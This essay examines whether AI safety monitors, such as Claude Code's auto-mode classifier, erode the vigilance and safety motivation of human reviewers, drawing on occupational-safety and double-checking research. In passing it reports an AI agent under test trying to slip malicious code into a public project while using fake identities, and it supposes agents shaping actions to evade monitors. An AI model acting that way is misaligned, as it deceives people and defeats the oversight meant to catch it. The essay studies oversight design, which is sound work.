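# Does delegating safety to AI weaken the safety motivation of the people who remain in the loop?

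## What is delegated to AI and what the reviewer still does

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. A wrong command can delete files, leak private code or wreck a live database. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore used to ask the developer for approval before every file write and shell command, as Anthropic explained in *Auto mode for Claude Code* when it launched an alternative called auto mode. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier, which is a separate model that sorts actions into safe and risky, screens each action first. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), safe actions run without a prompt, and the classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the developer's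 own environment. Claude then usually finds a safer route or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the manual prompts come back.

Under the old default, the developer's answer was the main check on a command. A developer looking at one of those prompts now knows that an automated check has been screening the session all along. That knowledge could make the developer read the command less carefully. It could also, more slowly and less visibly, make the developer feel that safety is the classifier's responsibility. Whether either effect occurs, and how much harm it would do, is an open empirical question, and the two effects need separate evidence.

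The developer in this example is a reviewer, a person who checks, approves or rates an AI system's work. The classifier is an AI monitor, an AI system that checks another system's outputs or actions and flags, blocks or rates them. Developers now commonly have a language model review an agent's actions, the reasoning text in which the agent plans them, or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models. "Human in the loop" usually means that a person must or may intervene before an AI system's output takes effect.

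The pressure to delegate comes from speed and volume. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can act faster than a person can review, or outside what the person knows. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents, notes that frequent approval prompts also slow development and lead to approval fatigue.

Scalable oversight, a more ambitious kind of delegation, uses AI to help people supervise AI whose work they could not judge well unaided. The term's meaning has shifted slightly since 2016, when Amodei and colleagues were concerned with making limited human oversight go far enough in training. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were concerned with systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which quotes both, finds no documented case of a leading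 AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production. In debate, one of the best-known proposals, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. Another approach splits a hard task into parts that people can check, then combines their judgments to assess the whole. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which describes this approach, it is unclear whether the existing proposals work for open-ended research tasks that are hard to supervise. The question about reviewers is therefore already practical for monitoring, but still largely prospective for debate and similar methods.

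Vigilance is sustained attention to rare signals, measured by how many real problems a reviewer detects. A reviewer who catches eight of ten errors that a tester deliberately put into the work is more vigilant than one who catches three, regardless of how hard either says they looked. Safety motivation is a person's willingness to exert effort for safety and the value they place on doing so. Either can be high when the other is low. An exhausted reviewer may care a great deal about safety and still miss a fault, and an indifferent one may catch a fault because it is obvious.

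### Five ways to divide the checking

Several people often share oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a division in which an operator watches individual outputs, a domain expert handles borderline cases and developers study the system's behaviour over time. Once an AI monitor is added, the order of the checks matters because it determines what the reviewer knows about the AI's verdict when making their own.

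Separate checking is the simplest design to reason about. The reviewer and the monitor judge the same item without seeing each other's result, and an agreed rule combines the two judgments (for instance, either one can stop the item). Anthropic used separate judgments of this kind for measurement when it compared its classifier with paid testers on the same dangerous commands. Under separate checking, the monitor's answer cannot sway the reviewer's, but the reviewer's effort could still drop, since they may know that a monitor exists and rely on it without seeing its answers.

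When the AI checks first, the reviewer sees its verdict on opening the item. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool highlights suspect regions on a head scan and scores the probability of a haemorrhage, and then a radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the flags and interprets the images. (The tool diagnoses and does not monitor another system, but the doctor's position is the same.) An unmarked scan also carries a verdict, because the doctor knows that the tool found nothing. If the tool has missed a bleed, catching it depends on how carefully the doctor examines a scan that seems clean.

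When the reviewer judges first, the AI acts as a backstop and looks for what the reviewer missed, as when hospital software flags a potential misdiagnosis. While judging, the reviewer knows only that another check will follow. The backstop can be designed to report each disagreement to the reviewer or to someone else. A reviewer who never hears about the misses has no way of noticing that their own checking has got worse.

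In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, the AI decides and passes only the doubtful cases to a person. The reviewer sees a small and unusual selection, and the arrival of a case is a sign that the monitor objected to something. In Claude Code that sign is coarse, because manual prompts return after the classifier has blocked several actions, so a prompt doesn't necessarily mean that it objected to the command now on the screen. The developer knows only in a general way that the classifier allowed the actions that ran without a prompt. If the monitor is at all accurate, problems are more common among the escalated cases than in the full stream, which may make it easier to stay alert. But even an alert reviewer can't catch a harmful action that the classifier rates as safe, because it never reaches them.

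The AI can also decide everything, with people auditing samples afterwards. Gaube and colleagues place this work under systemic oversight, in which people look at aggregate data over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system to prevent future harm. Unless the organiser mixes in blocked items and hides the labels, auditors will normally know that the AI approved what they are looking at, because only approved items took effect. Auditors are not in the loop in the strict sense, because they see the output only after it has taken effect.

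Workplaces combine these designs. The self-driving company Nuro runs Claude Code agents overnight while the classifier screens their actions, and staff have finished code changes to review by morning. Those engineers check almost no commands but remain fully responsible for checking the code. If they spent the saved time reading the code more closely, a fall in their attention to commands would be poor evidence of weaker safety motivation.

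### Why human checking still matters

A reviewer's inattention matters because monitors miss some harmful actions. When the safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks, the classifier missed 12% of them, and it still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so the 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use. *Shall We Approve?* compared approval systems on SABER, a benchmark for harmful agent actions, and found harmful outcomes in 14.8% to 21.2% of cases with six existing systems and in 6.7% with its own. Approval is difficult partly because a command's text does not determine its effect. The same clean-and-rebuild command can be harmless in one workspace and destructive in another. Approvers that judge only the text block dangerous commands and their safe counterparts alike, and a person who reads only the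 prompt has the same problem.

Monitors depend heavily on what an agent writes down, and they may also be losing some of that material. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues had anticipated. For example, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Some of Anthropic's production monitors already use tools from Lindsey's team that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

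Human reviewers sometimes catch what automated checks miss. In July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent under test tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer caught the code and refused it. Anthropic still advises developers to review Claude's actions themselves when they involve high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. This duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems covered by the act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

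However, *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents in companies, warns that mandated oversight can give false assurance when reviewers are unable to do the checking. Gaube and colleagues consider the most critical failure to be when an organisation gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so. If reviewers could never judge the work, an AI monitor cannot have weakened any useful vigilance, and it would be a mistake to blame it for what they miss.

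### The erosion argument

The worry that AI monitors weaken the safety effort of the people beside them rests on four premises:

1. Reviewers believe that the AI monitor catches most problems.
2. They therefore check less well.
3. The drop reflects weaker motivation or ownership, and not only tiredness, habit or a sensible shift of effort.
4. The loss outweighs what the monitor adds.

The full argument needs all four, and each can fail on its own.

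Reviewers may not hold the belief. Someone who has watched a monitor block harmless commands all week may rate it well below its true performance, and someone else may never think about how well it performs. Beliefs can also depend on which cases a reviewer sees. A developer who sees only escalated cases is often reminded of what the classifier catches and rarely of what it misses, whereas an auditor of approved actions sees the misses.

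Showing that reviewers check less well with a monitor requires comparing them with the same people, or similar ones, doing the same work without one. Low vigilance alone does not show that the monitor caused it. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but those users were reviewing manually, and most of the commands were probably safe anyway. If reviewers were barely reading before the monitor was introduced, it cannot have reduced their vigilance much. A monitor might even raise vigilance by reducing the number of items a person has to look at or by pointing out the suspicious line.

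If vigilance does fall, the cause determines whether reviewers have become less motivated or only less attentive, and each possible cause leads to different expectations. If reviewers are tired, rest should restore their vigilance. If they are approving out of habit, a new layout or an unfamiliar kind of prompt may break the habit. If they have sensibly shifted their effort, they should check more closely somewhere else. There is a hint of this in Claude Code, where users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but approve nearly all single commands. Weaker motivation should affect more of a reviewer's work than any of these. A reviewer who no longer sees safety as part of the job would presumably also do less where no monitor operates, for example by raising fewer concerns about faults that nobody asked them to look for.

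Suppose a reviewer catches 60 of 100 errors when working alone, but only 30 when a monitor is present. If the monitor catches 80 and either of them can stop an item, together they catch at least 80. The pair can catch fewer errors in total than the lone reviewer only if the monitor catches fewer than the lone reviewer did. In Anthropic's comparison, the classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did, so that condition seems unlikely to hold there.

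The plain count rests on two generous assumptions. The first is that reviewers never overrule a correct flag, though *READY or Not* cites empirical studies in which people teamed with AI did not reliably outperform the stronger of the two. The second is that all errors are equally bad. Suppose five of the 100 errors are severe and the monitor cannot detect them, perhaps because the agent shaped its actions to evade it. The reviewer caught three of these when working alone but catches only one when working with the monitor. The pair still catches at least 81 errors, compared with 60 for the reviewer alone, but misses two more severe ones. Whether the monitor has made the system safer then depends on how bad those two are.

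## Safety motivation and safety citizenship

To support the erosion argument, researchers would have to show that reviewers check less well because they care less about safety. They can't show this by counting the errors reviewers catch. Since about 2000, organisational psychologists have tried to measure how much people care about safety separately from their performance, mostly among factory, construction and hospital staff. They did not study people who monitor AI, but their findings suggest which of a reviewer's activities would suffer first if motivation fell, and how slowly the decline might appear.

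Mark Griffin and Andrew Neal, whose model much of this research follows, divide safe behaviour into two kinds. Safety compliance is what the job requires, such as wearing protective equipment. Safety participation is voluntary, such as suggesting a better procedure. Safety motivation underlies both. Neal and Griffin define it as a person's willingness to behave safely and the value they place on doing so (quoted in Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009, *Workplace Safety*). A person can have one without the other. For example, a reviewer may think that careful review matters and still be unwilling to spend another ten minutes on it at six in the evening.

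For someone who reviews a coding agent's work, compliance means opening every item, working through the checklist and recording a reason for each approval. The reviewer might also notice that the agent keeps re-creating a file that a developer told it to delete, even though each action passes the checklist on its own. Telling someone about the pattern is participation, because a reviewer who keeps quiet has still done the job as written.

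*Climate as a moderator of the relationship between leader-member exchange* (Hofmann, Morgeson and Gerras, 2003) calls voluntary acts of this sort safety citizenship. Safety citizenship overlaps so heavily with participation that Christian's team put both in one category. Hofmann's questionnaire has 27 items on six kinds of act, and workers rate how often they do each one, from never to frequently. *Safety citizenship behavior (SCB) in the workplace* (Curcuruto, Conchie and Griffin, 2019) gives sample items. Each kind of act has a fairly direct counterpart in AI review, although the items would need rewording.

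| Kind of safety citizenship | What the questionnaire asks about | A reviewer's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | Helping others with their safety duties | Showing a new reviewer how to work out what a script will delete |
| Stewardship | Protecting others in the group from a risky situation | Pausing an agent that is about to alter another team's database |
| Whistleblowing | Reporting people who break safety procedure | Reporting a colleague who approves items unread |
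| Civic virtue | Keeping up with changes in safety policy | Reading the notes on what the AI monitor does not check |
| Voice | Raising safety concerns at planning meetings | Objecting to a plan to give an agent access to live systems |
| Initiating change | Trying to make the way of working safer | Proposing a new check after spotting an odd pattern |

Curcuruto's team analysed 1,065 questionnaires from industrial workers in Britain, Italy, Russia and Switzerland and found that the six kinds of safety citizenship fell into two groups. Voice and initiating change were "challenging" acts, which try to alter how an organisation works. The other four were "affiliative" acts, which support colleagues and existing arrangements. The team also cites a 2013 study by Conchie in which intrinsic motivation (doing something because it seems worthwhile in itself) drove the challenging acts but not the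 affiliative ones. Later work also linked safety voice to psychological ownership.

If that pattern holds for reviewers, the main effect of weaker motivation would be fewer objections and proposals from them. An AI monitor is poorly suited to replacing these. It can flag a command that meets its criteria for danger, but someone else has to point out when those criteria are incomplete.

### What happened over time in one hospital

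Most studies of safety motivation survey people only once, so they can't show what came first. Neal and Griffin's 2006 study of an Australian hospital is more informative because they surveyed staff twice about safety climate, motivation and behaviour, and followed 135 people from one survey to the next. They also compared 33 work groups using five years of accident records.

Safety climate is how much priority staff think their workplace gives safety, judging by its policies, procedures and practices. It becomes a group climate when the people in a group largely agree. In the hospital, people whose groups had a better safety climate at the first survey had gained more safety motivation by the second. Higher motivation predicted more safety citizenship later, but not better compliance. At group level, improvements in safety behaviour preceded a fall in accidents.

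A plausible explanation for the missing link between motivation and compliance is that hospitals enforce required behaviour. An unmotivated nurse still has reasons to follow the procedure, such as a supervisor or the threat of a complaint, but no similar pressure makes the nurse propose a safer way to store two drugs with similar labels. If the same holds for AI review, reviewers who lose motivation would first stop volunteering concerns and suggestions. They would still complete the checklist, so a manager who tracked only completed reviews would not notice the change.

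Neal and Griffin expected motivation to lead to voluntary safety work, but they also found a link in the other direction. Staff who did more of this work at the first survey were more motivated at the second, so taking part seems to have increased motivation as well as resulting from it. One possible reason is that someone who reports a hazard and sees it fixed learns that reporting works. Another is that someone who sits on a safety committee comes to think of safety as part of who they are at work. The surveys do not show whether either reason explains the result.

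This result suggests that AI monitors could weaken safety motivation even if no one relaxes. For example, a reviewer might find something worth reporting about once a week. If a monitor then flags nine out of ten of those cases first, the reviewer has something to report only about every ten weeks. The reviewer's attitude is unchanged at first, but if reporting helped sustain it, it could fade over the following year. An experiment that lasts an afternoon would not detect this decline.

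By the same reasoning, delegation could also strengthen safety motivation. Reviewers can report a monitor's false alarms, missed cases and gaps in coverage. A company that invited these reports and acted on them might give reviewers more occasions to take part than they had before. On this account, the effect of delegation depends on how many occasions remain and whether anything comes of them.

The hospital evidence is thin, given how much the argument here relies on it. The 135 people were those who answered both times, so staff who had lost interest or left may be missing. Something that Neal and Griffin did not measure, such as a new and encouraging ward manager, could have raised citizenship first and motivation afterwards. The 33 groups are also a small sample for studying accidents, which are rare and badly recorded. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, 2016) mentions an American audit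 suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported. Reporting also depends partly on motivation, so a more motivated group may record more accidents even if it has fewer.

### How strong the link is

Christian's team pooled 90 studies of workplace safety in a meta-analysis. They measured each link as a correlation and corrected it for imprecise measurement. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, 1 means a perfect one, and −1 means a perfect one in which one thing falls as the other rises.

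| Link | Corrected correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Safety motivation and overall safety behaviour | 0.57 | 0.36 to 0.78 |
| Safety motivation and compliance | 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.68 |
| Safety knowledge and overall safety behaviour | 0.61 | 0.50 to 0.72 |
| Individual's view of safety climate and compliance | 0.48 | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Individual's view of safety climate and citizenship | 0.59 | 0.47 to 0.70 |
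| Group safety climate and accidents | −0.39 | −0.48 to −0.29 |

By the standards of psychology, 0.57 is a strong correlation. Its square is about 0.32, so differences in motivation are associated with roughly a third of the variation in safety behaviour. Christian's team could not make the comparison that would matter most for the erosion argument. They expected motivation to be more closely linked to citizenship than to compliance, but too few studies had measured motivation and citizenship together to test this.

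The 0.57 also draws partly on the hospital study. It comes from five samples totalling 1,393 people, of whom 986, including the 135 hospital staff, took part in studies by Neal, Griffin and their co-workers. In all five samples, people reported their own motivation and behaviour. Anyone who likes to appear responsible will score high on both, and that alone produces a correlation.

Christian and colleagues looked for this kind of bias and concluded that it was probably not a major concern. In their data, group safety climate correlated at least as strongly with behaviour taken from records or outside observers (0.69) as with self-reported behaviour (0.59). That is reassuring about climate, though the 0.69 comes from three samples. They had no such comparison for motivation. Only 12 of the 90 studies followed people over time, and they acknowledged that safe behaviour might cause motivation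 instead of the reverse, as the hospital result may suggest.

Their data also suggest that workers who lose motivation learn less about how to work safely. In a model they fitted to the pooled correlations, a little under half of motivation's estimated effect on behaviour ran through knowledge. They added that path after a first version of the model fitted the data only moderately well, so it needs a separate test. If the same is true in AI review, a reviewer who stops being curious about how agents fail would be worse at spotting failures a year later, even on a day when they try hard.

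More recent evidence complicates the idea that safety citizenship declines first. For *Safety performance behaviors of hospital nurses*, Chi, Gong and colleagues (2025) surveyed 269 nurses in Quanzhou, China. Motivation had a much stronger link with compliance (a standardised coefficient of 0.50) than with safety citizenship (0.20), the opposite of the Australian pattern. The link with citizenship was stronger among nurses who felt supported by their co-workers. Because all the measures came from one questionnaire, stable differences between people could account for much of the link with compliance, as conscientious nurses may report both that they care and that they follow the rules. Neal and Griffin studied changes over time, which removes some of that effect. Still, the nurse survey is a good reason not to assume that falling motivation would leave compliance unaffected.

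The reasons for a person's safety motivation may matter as well as its strength. Psychologists call safety motivation autonomous when people act from their own interests and beliefs, and controlled when they act under pressure, including pressure they put on themselves. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Social Safety Capital on Safety Citizenship Behavior*, surveyed 311 Chinese construction workers. Those with more autonomous motivation reported more safety citizenship. A difference of one standard deviation in autonomous motivation went with a difference of 0.42 standard deviations in citizenship. Workers who described better safety communication, more trust and shared safety goals also had more autonomous motivation (standardised coefficient 0.47).

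Zhang and colleagues measured only autonomous motivation, so their study can't show whether self-chosen motivation works better than pressure. They left out controlled motivation because they reasoned that citizenship is spontaneous by definition. They also ran their online survey at only one point in time. The link with communication is still suggestive for AI review, because a monitor may replace some conversations between people. If a reviewer used to ask a colleague about a strange command and now looks at the monitor's rating instead, the team loses a little of the contact that seems to go along with wanting to do more for safety.

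### A machine monitor switched on and off

Hospital hand-washing provides the nearest field test of what happens when an organisation introduces a machine monitor and later takes it away, which surveys can't show. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015) analysed more than three and a half years of data from 71 units at 42 hospitals, covering over 20 million occasions when caregivers should have cleaned their hands. Caregivers wore radio badges that let sensors record when they entered a patient's room and whether they used the soap or sanitiser dispenser. Managers could see each caregiver's record.

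Because the units switched the system on at different times over three years, Staats's team could separate the effect of the badges from general trends, such as a public hygiene campaign. Compliance rose from about 40% of occasions to about 55% on average, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016). UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that dispenser use rose from 28.4 to 46 times a day per bed, and that staff without badges did not change their habits. Use kept rising until about the twentieth month and then declined. After three years it was back to its first-month level, still well above its level before the system was switched on.

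Some units then stopped monitoring individuals but kept counting dispenser use. Hand-washing in those units fell below its level before the badges arrived, though the size of the drop is less certain than its direction. RFID Journal reports compliance of about 46% before monitoring and 44% after it ended, a relative fall of around 4%. UCLA Anderson Review reports 35 dispenser uses per bed per day before and 28.4 after, a fall of 19%. The measures differ, since dispenser use also depends on how many beds are occupied and how often staff enter the rooms, but the gap is wide enough that it would be unwise to rely on either number.

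Staats's team suggested that monitoring had crowded out the caregivers' own reasons for washing their hands. On this account, a nurse who used to wash for the patient's sake began to wash for the record and did not immediately regain the old motivation when monitoring ended. The team also suggested that staff may have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that management no longer cared. Either explanation would account for the drop in handwashing, and the researchers could not tell them apart because they never visited the hospitals and had no data on management practices.

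Another possible explanation is a shortage of money. Hospitals typically dropped the system after about a year, when the budget ran out, and they may also have cut other things that affect hand-washing, such as staffing. Only a small share of the units stopped using the system (nine according to Staats and colleagues, twelve according to RFID Journal), and they were not a random sample.

The units with the strongest hand-washing norms beforehand gained the most from monitoring, which fits poorly with a simple version of crowding out. If an outside incentive merely replaced an inner one, those units should have gained the least, because they had the most inner motivation to lose. Perhaps the badges supported existing norms while they were in use and did damage only when they were removed. Or perhaps units with strong norms had better managers, who made better use of the data.

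A change in effort can easily be mistaken for a change in motivation. In related research, the same four people found that caregivers washed their hands on 43% of room entries at the start of a twelve-hour shift and on 35% at the end. Nurses probably don't value their patients' safety less at the end of a shift. The drop within a single shift is also larger than the two-point drop that RFID Journal reports after the monitors were removed, so a lower washing rate is weak evidence about what caregivers value.

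The badges also differ from an AI monitor in that they tracked people, while an AI monitor like the classifier in Claude Code checks another machine's output. A badge leaves the whole task to the nurse and adds a reason to do it. An AI monitor takes over part of the reviewer's task, which removes a reason to do it. The large rise in hand-washing therefore doesn't suggest that reviewers will work harder beside an AI monitor. An exception might be a backstop that reports each error the reviewer missed, because it monitors the reviewer too.

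The result after monitoring was removed applies here a little better. If an AI monitor fails, or a company stops paying for it, the remaining reviewers may not return to their earlier standard. A company that relies on human review as a fallback would need to test whether it still works, since the hospitals' experience suggests that people's habits and their reasons for keeping them can both weaken while a machine does the monitoring.

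Research on newer monitors that use AI has not yet shown how staff respond to them over years. In *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings*, Lin, Lv and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, most of them small tests of whether the technology could recognise hand-washing. Accuracy reached 95% in models built for a particular intensive care unit but dropped to 56% in models meant to work more generally. Lin's team called for trials in ordinary use and for research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgment. Until someone runs such trials, the badge study remains the better guide to long-term responses.

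### Two ways to read a new monitor

Research on safety climate yields opposite predictions about how an AI monitor affects reviewers' motivation, depending on how they interpret the monitor. Zohar and Luria (2005) argue that employees infer management's true priorities from what it does rather than what it formally declares. Its actions are most revealing when goals compete, such as worker safety and productivity. Spending money on an AI monitor is one such action.

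Reviewers may therefore take it as proof that management means what it says about safety. The safety climate would then improve, motivation would follow as it did in the Australian hospital, and reviewers would raise more concerns, including about matters that the monitor doesn't cover. The meta-analysis offers some support, because workers who thought well of their employer's safety systems (its policies, procedures and other measures) also reported safer behaviour, with a correlation of 0.38. An AI monitor would count as such a system. But conscientious workers may both behave more safely and rate safety systems more highly, so the correlation does not show that installing a system makes anybody safer.

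The opposite reading is that safety is now the responsibility of the monitor, or of the team that runs it. The 2003 study by Hofmann, Morgeson and Gerras makes this plausible because it shows that people's view of what their job includes can expand. Employees who had a good relationship with their leader counted more safety citizenship as part of their role, provided that the safety climate was good. They were returning good treatment by doing more of what the group valued. Hofmann and colleagues did not study whether new equipment can narrow that view again. If it can, a reviewer might stop reporting odd patterns without feeling any less responsible for the job, because the reviewer no longer sees reporting them as part of it.

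How reviewers interpret the monitor probably depends on what management does with the time it saves. Suppose two companies install the same monitor. One keeps its reviewers' hours the same, asks them to look into patterns the monitor can't assess, and fixes the problems they report. The other doubles the number of agents each reviewer supervises. Reviewers at the second company have good reason to conclude that the monitor was installed to speed up work, whatever management said when announcing it.

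Both readings can also be true of one person. A reviewer may become more convinced that the company takes safety seriously and therefore feel free to leave safety to the company. Safety climate scores would then rise while voluntary reports fell. A drop in reports about dangerous commands could just mean that the classifier now catches them first, so reports on problems the monitor doesn't cover, such as objections to a careless launch plan, would be better evidence of motivation.

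## Diffusion of responsibility and social loafing between checkers

A reviewer may also do less beside an AI monitor simply because something else is checking the same work. Psychologists have studied this among people for more than fifty years and describe two separate effects. Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less responsible for acting because others could act too. Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone.

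Diffusion of responsibility concerns whether a person acts at all. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, credit the concept to John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 work on bystanders in emergencies. When anyone in a crowd could call an ambulance, each person can assume someone already has. Likewise, a reviewer who notices an agent behaving oddly can assume the monitor has logged it and the team running the monitor knows.

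Social loafing is the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. In early experiments, people pulled a rope less hard and clapped more quietly when they did it with others. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams pooled this research in 1993 and argued that people work at a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to help produce a result they value. Loafing should therefore increase when nobody can see who contributed what, when a partner already does the job well, when one person's work repeats another's, or when the task seems unimportant. The first three conditions can easily hold for a reviewer working behind a good monitor.

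A reviewer who loafs for these reasons may value safety as much as before but see little point in reading a command that the classifier has already passed. In that case, only the reviewer's willingness to make an effort has fallen, and it should recover once the effort makes a difference again.

### Two people checking the same work

Much of the experimental work on double checking comes from Dietlind Cymek and co-workers at the Technical University of Berlin. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an experiment with 36 people in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. Participants did two jobs of their own and watched an automated system that diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber and chose a response. They could verify a diagnosis by opening two sets of raw data. Some participants worked alone. The others believed the person at the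 next workstation was watching the same system, and the experimenters told them only the pair's joint result would count.

Lone participants fully verified 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while participants in pairs each verified 85, about a quarter fewer. The gap tended to widen over the 48 minutes, as lone participants checked slightly more and paired ones slightly less. Together, the members of a pair verified 125 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. Two people working independently, each checking as much as a lone participant, would have covered about 137. The two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated or liable they said they felt.

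The automation never failed in that experiment, so it measured how people checked the automation but not whether they caught failures. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) included failures, and people who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer of them than people working alone. The two members of a pair together did no better than one person. Cymek told some people in pairs to expect feedback on their own performance afterwards. They monitored and caught failures about as well as people working alone, and their pairs outperformed a single person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, an earlier experiment with a similar task, also found that the prospect of individual feedback reduced loafing.

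The effect of feedback is the best evidence that motivation is involved. Expecting a personal score can't make people less tired or improve their eyesight, so those who shared the task without feedback probably could have tried harder. The effect is weaker evidence about safety motivation specifically, because people who try harder for a good score may care mainly about the score, much as the hospital staff with radio badges may have washed their hands because it was being recorded.

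In these experiments two people watched an automated system at the same time, which resembles two reviewers sharing responsibility for one agent. An AI monitor more often checks before or after the reviewer. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked one after the other. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. In a "blinded" version, the second checker could not see the first one's verdicts, and neither of them loafed. In a "nonblinded" version, second checkers saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, checked much less and missed more defects. They did not put the saved effort into the parallel task that was theirs alone, which counts against the charitable explanation that they had moved it to more useful work. In both versions,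 pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

The partner's reliability seems to matter a good deal. Cymek describes an older experiment on checking documents, in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. In a study of inspectors looking for flaws in copper components, telling some second inspectors that their partner was very experienced made no difference to how many flaws they found, perhaps because they could see that the partner was catching only 66%. If reviewers respond to AI monitors similarly, seeing a monitor make mistakes would protect them against loafing better than a warning in the manual.

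Cymek's own 2024 experiments, however, produced mostly null results. Participants searched simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden among decoy Fs and visual noise. Each image stayed blurred until the participant moved a small window over it with the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of the image each person uncovered and for how long. Only one image in ten contained a target.

The first experiment, with 60 people, was blinded. Members of pairs searched as long and as widely as lone inspectors. On average, first inspectors found 4.5 of the nine targets per block, second inspectors 4.1 and lone inspectors 3.6, but the differences were not significant. The computers were not really connected, and Cymek formed the teams afterwards by combining two people's results. Together, a pair found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for a lone inspector.

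In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner. A script placed the marks correctly for three quarters of the session and then stopped, which left nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors 8.9 and lone inspectors 7.6. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant. After the marks stopped, second inspectors found an average of 3.1 of the nine targets and lone inspectors 3.2.

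With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, so the result doesn't rule one out. It does suggest that the large drop in 2022 depended on something in that set-up. Cymek proposes workload as the explanation, because the 2022 participants had other tasks to do at the same time and the 2024 participants did not. If that is right, AI review may be prone to the same drop, because a developer who answers an agent's prompts is usually in the middle of something else.

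The evidence is mixed on whether hiding the partner's verdicts prevents loafing. In the sequential experiments, nobody loafed when the verdicts were hidden, so knowing that another check exists need not reduce effort. However, the pairs in the 2016 experiment could not see each other's verdicts either, and they still checked less. One possible reason is that they were watching an automated system that never failed, so they had no evidence that a second check would ever matter. When Cymek compared the two 2024 experiments on the final block of images, blinded pairs found 70% of the targets and nonblinded pairs found 67%, a difference that gives little reason to prefer either arrangement.

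Making the reviewer's own work visible has better support. One piece of evidence is the feedback result. Another is that first inspectors in the nonblinded experiment, who expected a colleague to see their marks, spent longer on each image than lone inspectors, though the difference just missed statistical significance. A company could copy this arrangement by having reviewers judge before the monitor does and then showing each reviewer where the monitor disagreed. Nobody in these experiments expected a machine to assess them, so we don't know whether reviewers would respond to a monitor as they do to a colleague.

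### A robot in the first position

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first human checker with a robot. Their 42 participants, all students, searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. As in the mammogram task, they uncovered blurred images with the mouse. One group believed a robotic arm called Panda had inspected each board before them. They saw Panda's red marks on the boards and had to find anything it had missed. The experimenters had staged the inspection and supplied the marks. The other group worked alone while Panda appeared to inspect a different set of boards.

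The images came in four blocks with 24 defects each. The robot, Panda, marked the first three blocks perfectly. In the last block, it marked 19 defects and missed five. People working after Panda found 3.3 of those five on average, while people working alone found 4.2.

The groups did not differ clearly on any other measure. Both uncovered roughly 90% of each image, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image at the start to about 11 by the end. On a seven-point scale, both groups strongly agreed that they had put in a lot of effort and done a very good job. Both also agreed that they had felt responsible for the task, with no significant difference between them, but a single question asked after the session is a weak measure of responsibility.

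The people who checked the boards after the robot kept moving the mouse over them at the usual pace, but Cymek and colleagues suggest that they processed less of what it uncovered. Similarly, pilots have looked at a display of the autopilot's mode without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation. For AI review, this means that a log showing that a reviewer opened every file and spent four minutes on each would not show that the reviewer had read them properly.

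Whether this counts as loafing depends on why attention fell. The participants may have seen little point in concentrating when Panda did the job so well, which would be loafing as Karau and Williams explain it. They may instead have learned from 72 correct marks in a row that unmarked areas were clean, which is closer to automation complacency. Or they may have missed defects because there were so few to find. Lone participants had 24 to find in every block, whereas those behind the robot had none left to find for three blocks, and people miss rare targets more often even when they work alone. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Repeating it with individual feedback, as in the 2018 study, would help, since people who had been loafing should then catch more of the robot's misses.

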